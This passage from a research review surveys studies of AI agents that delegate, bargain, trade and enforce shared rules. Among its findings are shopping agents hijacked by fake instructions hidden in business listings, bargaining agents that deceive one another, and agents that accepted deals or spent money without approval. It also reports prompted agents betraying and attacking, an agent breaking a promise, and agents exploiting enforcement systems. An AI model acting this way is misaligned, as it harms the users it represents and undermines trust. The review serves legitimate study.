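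The effect of human error is harder to predict with two machines than with one. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) model two machines that can each act or ask a human for guidance. In one case, both machines share the human's goals, and each has an act that is best whatever the other does, but they are unsure which act it is. Both ask for guidance if they are uncertain enough and the human is reliable enough. In another case, the machines don't know whether their interests conflict. For some beliefs, one machine becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less reliable, which is the opposite of what happens with one machine.

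### Delegating to an agent with different beliefs and values

People face the same problem when they decide whether to trust a machine. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that people often delegate to agents whose values differ from theirs. An investor may use a financial adviser who charges fees she would rather not pay, because he is better than she is at choosing investments.

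Herrmann and colleagues first ask when a principal should be willing to let an agent decide for her, whatever the decision is. If the two have the same values, she must totally trust the agent's beliefs. That is, if she learns only that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the condition is even harder to meet and amounts to nearly perfect alignment. Whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer that act too.

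Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone will offer her a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The agent shares her values and will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if the agent says 60% and impossible if the agent says 40%.

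If the bet costs 0.5, an agent deciding for her takes it only when it is going to rain, so delegating is worth 0.25 to her on average. Deciding for herself is worth nothing, because she can't tell when to bet. If the bet costs 0.9, both she and the agent would always refuse it, and if it costs 0.3, both would always accept. Delegating is therefore never worse for her than deciding for herself. But she and the agent still disagree, because if she heard the agent say 60%, she would want to take the bet at 0.9, and the agent would refuse it.

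An agent's abilities also affect which decisions arise. Suppose a business owner can earn 100 from opportunities she finds on her own, and an AI system can find opportunities worth 200 but uses 30% of the proceeds in ways she doesn't value. She gets 140 by delegating, so she is better off despite the misalignment. If the system's deals also carried a 10% risk of losing her 500, her expected gain would fall to 90 and she should keep making the decisions herself. Herrmann and colleagues warn that greater reach may lead to better situations but also to worse ones, such as high-stakes automated negotiations that people would never have entered.

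Their results assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences, which real AI systems may not have. They argue that delegation would be harder still with systems whose goals people can't easily inspect.

A person can lose real authority to an AI adviser without formally delegating any. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) points out that a manager may keep the right to approve a decision while an AI system proposes the options and explains the trade-offs. The company that sells the system has already influenced its recommendations through training, which the manager's organisation usually can't change.

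Park tested how much AI models' recommendations could change, using 20 business scenarios with two options each. Training an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to follow its developer's values made it much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Leading commercial models were at least about as rigid. In a separate test, the training also changed how the model ranked the interests of groups affected by a decision. A manager can still reject a model's advice, but better prompts can change that advice only within the limits of the vendor's training.

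## Whether AI agents capture the gains from trade

An AI agent that buys and sells for a person chooses which offers to make and which to accept. The person gains only if the agent finds deals worth making and refuses the rest. Researchers have used markets and bargaining games to test whether agents do this, and companies have begun to offer agents that spend their users' money.

### A week of trading in an office

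Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the people they represented.

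The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent, whose owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, stayed in character while bargaining the price of a folding bike down from $75 to $65. Another bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants rated the deals as about fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The $4,000 that buyers paid doesn't measure how much people gained, because a price only determines how the buyer and seller split the gain. Anthropic reports prices and satisfaction, neither of which shows how many good deals the agents missed.

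### How much of the possible gain agents capture

Missed gains are easier to measure in a game where researchers assign the values. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game to compare 216 people with language models and a purpose-built program. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values, between $0.10 and $1, for the other colours. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, the first can swap it for the second's green chip, and they gain $0.30 and $0.40 respectively. Each player proposes three trades, which the other two can accept or refuse.

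People received their gains in cash. The models and the program then played from the same starting positions, always against their own kind. These are the shares of the largest possible total gain that each group captured:

| | 2 colours | 3 colours | 4 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose-built program** | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| **GPT-4o** | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| **People** | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 42% | 42% | 37% |

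Even ideal players would probably capture less than 100% of the gains from trade, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that private values prevent some worthwhile trades. The Bayesian program used each acceptance or refusal to update its estimates of the other players' values, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The other players often refused, but it still captured the most.

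GPT-4o did about as well as people, but it bargained differently. In the three-colour game, its successful proposals offered an average of 1.8 chips for every chip requested and earned it $0.44. People's successful proposals were close to one for one and earned them $1.21, while the program's earned it $3.17. GPT-4o's generous offers didn't hurt its group much, since another copy of GPT-4o received whatever it gave away. Such offers could be expensive against a tougher opponent, but Qian and colleagues didn't test this because they never mixed the groups. The models they tested also date from 2024, and the players couldn't talk to each other.

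Newer models capture more of the gains from trade in a simpler setting. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between pairs of agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and price of a supply contract, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The pairs reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, assuming no loss from delay.

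But delay usually reduces the gain from a deal. The agents took about three rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. If each extra round shrinks the gain by a tenth, for instance, a deal worth 100 in the first round is worth 81 in the third. Under the experiment's penalties for delay, the agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gain by bargaining slowly.

A high rate of agreement can also mean that agents are accepting bad deals. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the strongest. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) therefore includes cases where the seller's minimum price is above the buyer's maximum, so the right result is no deal.

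### Finding someone to trade with

The researchers chose the trading partners in both of those games, but a real buyer also has to find a seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies the whole process in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version of the market, 100 agents buy on behalf of customers and 300 sell on behalf of businesses. A customer might want particular dishes from a restaurant with live music. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the usual price of the dishes to the customer, and any other order is worth nothing. If the dishes usually cost $20, a full match at $18 leaves her $22 better off, while a $15 order from a restaurant without music leaves her $15 worse off.

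When shopping agents received a list of the three best-matching businesses, those running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries and go through pages of results. Even then, the leading models did better than a rule of always buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

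The agents also favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. This gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The preference does no harm if all the offers are equally good. But if shoppers behave this way, a business gains more by replying quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

Some businesses in the simulation tried to cheat by inventing awards or hiding fake instructions to the shopping agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, while GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent every payment to a business that used fake instructions. The customers and businesses were all synthetic. Because the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, a dishonest business had no reputation to lose, which may make such a market look more vulnerable than one with repeat customers.

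### Who gets the larger share

Anthropic secretly ran its office market four times in parallel, though people exchanged goods from only one run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. The folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, though the seller and buyer were the same people. Items offered by Opus were also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

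People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. The average fairness rating was 4.06 for deals made by Haiku and 4.05 for deals made by Opus, on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample was also too small to rule out a modest preference.

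Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who gave it paid no less than others. However, the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic hadn't tried to make the market especially competitive.

Liang and Xu found that a stronger model isn't always a better bargainer. Among models from the same company, the stronger one tended to get the larger share of the gain, but between models from different companies, bargaining style could matter more than strength. When both sides used models from the same company, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when selling to other companies' models.

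They also found that the losses each side would incur by waiting, which each agent's prompt stated, explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's settings produced. Bargaining theory predicts this, because a party known to be patient can hold out for better terms. An order to be aggressive doesn't change what either side loses by waiting, which may be why it had so little effect in Anthropic's market.

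In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents information about their partner's preferences. The agents described those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals, because they often made concessions without asking for what they most wanted in return. Opening offers influenced the final terms more than the parties' priorities did. This is a problem for the trades Ord and Tomasik describe, in which each side gives up what it values least.

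True information can reduce the total gains from trade, according to *Who Should Know What?* (2026). An agent may use what it learns to demand more for itself, and the group can end up with less. Agents may also mislead each other about what they know. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by bargaining agents in simulated sales.

### Agents in public use

Businesses already use agents for routine contracts. Walmart negotiates with thousands of its smaller suppliers through agents from the company Pactum. Consumers are more cautious. Iowa Public Radio's *What to know before using AI agents for holiday shopping* (2026) cites a US National Retail Federation survey in which 59% of consumers planned to use AI for their Black Friday shopping in 2026. But only 6% of those using AI let it make purchases, and 45% said nothing would persuade them to, according to Infostart's *Ismét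 ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026). Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents make 0.4% of the world's online purchases.

Their caution is reasonable. In November 2026 the payments company Visa published a test of 22 models on 15 shopping tasks. The model had to find out through conversation what a customer needed, then choose a suitable product or decide not to buy. The models as a group passed 57% of attempts, and the best model passed 82%. As a group, they passed all three attempts at a task only 34% of the time. The model bought something in 54% of the failed attempts, so nearly a quarter of all attempts ended in an unjustified purchase. Some of those products may still have suited the customer, because a model also failed if it bought without asking about all her requirements.

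Agents have also made deals that their users didn't want. In September 2026, Meta introduced Muse, an agent that can shop and book appointments. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports that a man selling a keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars complained that Muse had accepted a low offer, given the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without his approval. The buyer waited outside for about 20 minutes and left a bad rating. Meta replied that the seller had authorised Muse to send messages for him. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes an agent that got a company founder a speaking slot in Davos for a $30,000 fee that he couldn't afford. These stories show that two agents can agree on a deal that isn't a Pareto improvement for the people they represent, but they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

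An agent also can't trade with a business that refuses to deal with it. Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after its launch, and eBay bans shopping agents it hasn't approved. Amazon cites security and privacy, but The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* points out that agents could threaten its advertising business. Amazon is forecast to sell nearly $84 billion of advertising this year, much of it to sellers who pay to appear higher in search results. Shoppers who send an agent don't see those adverts. How much people gain from these agents therefore depends partly on the bargaining power of the companies that own the marketplaces.

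### What happens when agents have opposed values and real power

The agents in these studies mostly wanted different goods or better prices. None had a moral objection to what the other side would do with its gains, and none could take what it wanted by force. In the chip game, the software also carried out every trade the players agreed on. The results are therefore good evidence that AI agents can find mutually beneficial deals, but they reveal little about whether agents would trade if they could take the other side's goods instead.

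Other studies cover parts of this question. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained agents with 25 pairs of opposed values to agree on a plan, but the values came from assigned roles. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) found that agents that could communicate and transfer resources, but not produce anything, made no substantial transfers to one another. It concludes that economic relations follow the rights and constraints that the environment enforces, which fits Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on property and contract. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closest to a test with real power, because its agents can attack or hold back, but it studies conflict rather than trade.

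An experiment on trade between powerful opponents could start from Ord's two donors. Suppose two AI agents each control $100 and support opposing campaigns. As in Pelc's model, a dollar for one campaign cancels a dollar for the other. If each agent values a dollar for a shared charity α times as much as a dollar for its own campaign, a deal in which both give all their money to the charity is worth 200α to each.

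The researchers would then let either agent try to seize the other's money. Suppose an attack destroys $40 of the $200, and whoever strikes first has a 70% chance of taking the remaining $160 for its campaign. A surprise attack is then worth

0.7 × 160 − 0.3 × 160 = 64.

A binding deal is worth more than this if α is above 0.32. The researchers could run the experiment with one charity that the agents value at 0.2 and another they value at 0.5. If trade discourages attacks in the way Salib and Goldstein expect, attacks should be much rarer with the second charity.

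Other versions could remove the enforcement. With α at 0.5, keeping the deal is worth 100 to each agent, but an agent that cheats while the other keeps the deal gets 150. The researchers could also let one agent grow stronger each round, to test whether the other attacks early, as Fearon's model predicts. That version would also test Mohseni's concern that trade offers less protection as one side loses its leverage. If the first to strike had a 95% chance of winning, a deal would be worth more than an attack only if α were above 0.72.

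The agents would need to actually hold different values and be able to take from each other. A model that has only been told to support a campaign may be playing a part, so the researchers should train the agents towards opposed goals and check that they pursue those goals in unrelated tasks. A model might also avoid any option labelled "attack" because of its earlier training. Researchers would learn more by giving each agent a working way to take money from the other's account, inside a sealed system, and seeing whether the agent uses it.

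## Whether AI agents learn and keep shared rules

An AI agent may keep a rule because the rule is in its prompt, because other agents punish violations, or because keeping it serves the agent's own goals. If researchers write a rule into every agent's prompt and the agents obey, the experiment shows that they follow instructions, not that rules can bind agents with different values, since rival companies or states won't all give their agents the same prompt. Showing that rules can bind such agents would take agents that could gain by breaking a rule but keep it anyway, either because others enforce it or because keeping it benefits them in the long run. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers kept their rule for these reasons.

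### What silly rules are for

People enforce some rules that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls these silly rules. One example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although cold arrows work too. The others mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers.

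The 2018 argument is that silly rules help people see whether enforcement is working. A person may rarely learn whether others would defend her against a thief, but she can see every day whether they object when someone uses the wrong feathers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, an outsider can break a rule in front of a victim and a bystander, and does so unless the bystander punishes rule-breakers. The victim gains 1 if the outsider keeps an important rule and loses 1 if the outsider breaks it. The victim gains and loses nothing from a silly rule, but still learns from the outsider's choice whether the bystander punishes. Ignoring the small amount agents lose by showing that they will punish, staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers.

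Suppose an agent still estimates that 60% of members punish, but has lost confidence, so the estimate carries the weight of only two observations, 1.2 for and 0.8 against. Seeing a single bystander who doesn't punish lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and staying in the group looks like a mistake. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, the agent can check its estimate about nine times for every time it risks a real loss.

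When 60% of members really were punishers and punishers lost little by punishing, about three quarters of the groups with this many silly rules survived the loss of confidence, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for their members because they would have lost by staying.

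Too many silly rules can also make membership a net loss for punishers. If 60% of a group are punishers, a victim gains 0.2 on average from an important interaction. Each agent is the victim half the time, so membership is worth 0.1 per important interaction. If showing that one will punish lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02 in every interaction, the punisher loses 0.02 per important interaction in a group without silly rules. If nine in ten interactions are silly, the loss is 0.2, which is more than membership is worth. In a group already confident about enforcement, silly rules only made collapse more likely.

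The researchers decided in advance who would punish, and every agent knew the rules. The simulation therefore explains why trivial rules might be useful, but it does not show whether artificial agents can learn to follow any rules.

### Learning to punish and obey

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, trained agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts with no skills and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours on a grid. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. An agent that ate a poisonous berry began to get only 1 point per berry 100 steps later. Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from the target.

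Some populations had no rule, some had a rule against the poisonous berry, and some had that rule plus a silly one against a harmless berry. When an agent broke a rule, the other agents saw it change colour. Any agent that then hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

Without a rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after they ate it. With a rule, they first stopped firing at innocent agents, then became good at hitting rule-breakers, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. The penalty for being hit equaled the reward from nearly nine berries and came much sooner than the poison's effects, so it was easier to learn from.

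Populations with the silly rule ate fewer poisonous berries, probably because they got more practice at punishing and being punished. Some populations with only the useful rule later went back to firing at innocent agents, but none with both rules did. The silly rule also had a downside, because each justified hit reduced the group's total score by 20 points and each mistaken one reduced it by 55. Populations with both rules earned more in total only in the middle of training.

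These agents had no prompt and no built-in respect for rules, so they obeyed because others punished them when they didn't. But the researchers supplied the rules and gave agents 15 points for each justified punishment. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers lose something by punishing and need their own reason to do it.

Both studies are now dated. Köster and co-authors published another paper on the subject in 2022. Sarkar and colleagues described a system in 2023 in which agents learned what their group disapproved of by watching whom it punished, and this made the norms more stable. Most newer experiments use language models, which have already learned a great deal about human rules in training.

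### The first experiments with language models

In a 2024 experiment, Sarkar and colleagues put a newcomer running GPT-4 into a farming village. Chieftains announced which fruit to pick, and the other villagers followed fixed programs and criticised anyone who picked the wrong one. The newcomer had a "normative module" that predicted whether the villagers would criticise an action. The module compared these predictions with each chieftain's orders and gave more weight to chieftains whose orders matched.

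When the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains, the newcomer picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time. When five villagers ignored the only chieftain, it learned to ignore him too. Without the module, GPT-4 did worse in both cases. The newcomer learned from other agents which rule was in force, but its prompt had told it to be a good citizen, so the experiment did not test whether it would keep a rule against its own interests.

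In GovSim, also from 2024, language models negotiated over a common resource. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists it among studies in which cooperation was often fragile and usually needed communication or special agents to last. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another 2024 study found that language models could develop metanorms just by talking to each other. Metanorms are norms about punishing those who fail to punish.

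### Communities with different values

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied what agents cared about and observed the effect on their community. They put 25 agents running GPT-4o in a world with three factories. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day to stay alive and started with enough for about a week. Agents could work, explore, talk, give resources away, merge factories, create new agents or attack each other. A successful attacker killed its victim and took everything the victim owned.

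The researchers set the agents' values through prompts, using ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They told the agents in some communities to value power and dominance, and those in others to reject power and treat everyone as equals. GPT-5 then searched the records for behaviour such as betrayal and deception.

Telling agents to value power was strongly correlated with both betrayal and deception (0.87 for each, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and communities of these agents stayed small. It was also correlated with cooperation (0.67), though cooperation wasn't always peaceful. One agent invited another to join it in a "guaranteed attack".

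Telling agents to reject power reduced betrayal (−0.87) and deception (−0.97) but made the community more fragile. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size at which a community was stable and the smaller size below which it tended to collapse. The gap between the two was 19 agents with ordinary agents, 11.2 without the desire for power, and 5.4 without benevolence.

Removing a dangerous value didn't make the community safe. One possible reason is that survival depended on merging factories. If the agents were spread evenly across three equal factories, each would get only about two thirds of a unit a day, compared with almost a full unit if they all worked in one merged factory. Agents told to reject control over others may have been less willing to take over a factory.

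This study shows that values matter in a world where nothing forbids or punishes an attack. The chance of success depended on the difference in wealth between the two agents, and an attacker lost nothing if it failed. An agent attacking an equally wealthy agent with 8 units had an even chance of winning them, so it would gain 4 units on average. A self-interested agent therefore had a reason to attack even if it did not value power.

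Researchers could turn this into a test of rules by fining attackers. A fine of 5 units would make that attack a net loss. If agents told to value power then stopped attacking, enforcement would have restrained them without changing their values. A harder version would leave the other agents to collect the fine themselves, at some cost.

Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns with a model from Mistral. But a value written in a prompt may be closer to a role than a goal, and they warn that its effects may be temporary.

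### Spreading cooperation by argument

Hsing and colleagues asked whether one cooperative agent could change the behaviour of others. Two teams of five played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, teammates spoke in turn and then voted on whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both defected, each lost 3. If only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. Three rounds, including the last, counted 3, 5 and 10 times as much.

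Researchers created a "seed agent" by training Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on arguments for cooperation written by a larger model. Teams of five unmodified Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, while teams of four unmodified agents and one seed cooperated in 62.2%. Seeds also influenced models from other families. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did better than the seed when instructed to promote cooperation and worse without that instruction.

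Hsing and colleagues tested whether the arguments mattered by letting the seeds announce their votes but not explain them. With one seed, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%, which suggests that the seed had persuaded its teammates by giving reasons.

The results with more seeds are harder to interpret. Three votes are a majority in a team of five, so three silent seeds could still make their own team cooperate. Yet cooperation fell from 89% to 50%, and the two teams' combined score was zero. Both results would occur if one team always cooperated and the other always defected, so the fall may have had little to do with unpersuaded teammates.

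Some of the effect lasted. When unmodified agents replaced the seeds in three-seed teams that had reached full cooperation, the cooperation rate fell only to 82.5%. The remaining agents could still see the results of earlier rounds, so they may have been responding to that record rather than following a norm they had adopted. Seeds could also spread harmful behaviour. A seed trained to argue for defection cut cooperation among agents running a Llama model from 62% to 13%.

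Nobody punished defectors in this game, and following a seed's advice didn't always serve a team's interests. A team that always cooperated against one that always defected would lose 150 points, twice what it would lose by defecting too. The seeds' training examples left out arguments for retaliation, so the seeds' advice could make a team easy to exploit. The unmodified agents also had no strong goals to give up. The experiment is good evidence that language models can persuade each other to cooperate, but weak evidence that agents with opposed goals would keep a rule.

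A second game came closer to testing whether agents benefit from cooperating. The 100 agents needed both sugar and spice to survive, traded in pairs, and could break a deal after agreeing to it. They also remembered how partners had treated them. Trained agents mostly traded honestly even when every agent was prompted to exploit others, and this kept most of them alive. In populations made up entirely of trained agents, the agents completed 91.5% of trades and 85% of the agents avoided starvation, compared with 21.6% and 13% for untrained agents.

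But cooperation spread poorly in this game. When Hsing and colleagues mixed trained agents with neutral ones, trades between two neutral agents succeeded about 35% of the time with no trained agents present and 38% when half the population was trained. Late in the game, the rate was higher with half the population trained, at 55% compared with 18% when no agents were trained. An agent that trades in pairs has to win over its partners one by one, rather than reaching everyone at once as it could by arguing in front of its whole team.

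### Promises without a court

The worlds in *AI Agent Economics* come closest to a society that has to make its own rules. The study's main findings come from comparing 24 worlds in which agents could earn energy by working. In each, six agents running GPT or DeepSeek models could survive for up to 25 days. They started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay active, plus a little for each call to the model. An agent that earned nothing would run out in about eight days at the average rate of use. Each day, three cybersecurity tasks offered rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units.

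The software checked the work, counted votes and carried out transfers, but it didn't make anyone tell the truth or keep a promise. In most of the worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the tasks, and candidates began to offer tasks in return for votes. One agent promised another a task, won the election, gave the tasks to three others and later admitted breaking its promise. In six worlds, the elected leader had no such power, and the software assigned tasks at random. The study found no promises of tasks in those worlds, and work and energy were spread more equally than in six comparable worlds where the leader chose.

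Across the 24 worlds, the study counted 54 promises of access to tasks. Agents kept 15 and clearly broke 2. A promise counted as broken only if the candidate had won, controlled the tasks and had no excuse under the promise's terms, so most of the other 37 probably never came due. The study also counted 20 loans, but it included only those repaid within a day, so the total doesn't show how reliable borrowers were.

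Agents' behaviour followed what they stood to gain or lose more than the wording of their prompt. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often they rescued others who were about to run out of energy. When a separate change meant that energy no longer affected survival, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched pairs of worlds, but agents still competed for tasks and traded them for votes.

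This is better evidence for shared rules than obedience to a prompt would be. Nobody told the agents to keep promises, and a leader who broke one risked losing the next election. In 18 cases, an agent admitted a failure and stayed out of the following election. But language models also learn from their training that people should keep their word, and the study can't separate the effect of that training from the risk of losing votes. The agents wanted the same scarce tasks but didn't hold opposed values, so the worlds tested rivalry more than moral disagreement.

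They were also very small. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that nobody has yet built a true society of AI agents, which would need individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and a large population. They point out that a team of coding agents with different jobs doesn't qualify, because the agents all serve the same goal.

### Whether agents respond to enforcement

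Agents may cooperate because they are imitating each other, expecting a reward or following a norm, and their behaviour can look the same in each case. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to separate these causes. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each could put up to 10 tokens into a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Each token given returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the agent that gave it.

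Asking agents after each round what others typically gave, and what they ought to give, raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. Social pressure had less effect. Agents that gave less than their partners got worse ratings and fewer chances to choose their next group, but this barely changed what they gave in the next round. Discussion had a much larger effect. The prompt told agents they could adjust to what the group seemed to expect, so some of their conformity may have come from the instructions. All four models in the main experiment were small.

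Punishment may work differently on language models than on people. In a similar game described in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered language models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. One fairly large model mostly punished those who gave little, but others tended to punish those who gave more, and the threat of such punishment can't support a rule that agents should contribute.

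More capable agents might punish more accurately, but they might also use enforcement to attack others. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, although nobody had trained or prompted them to. Systems designed to resist exploitation did so in three simulated environments, and still penalised violations at a similar or lower cost. Hadfield and Weingast assumed that an institution could reliably tell everyone who had broken the rules, but among AI agents that institution would need protection from the agents it judges.
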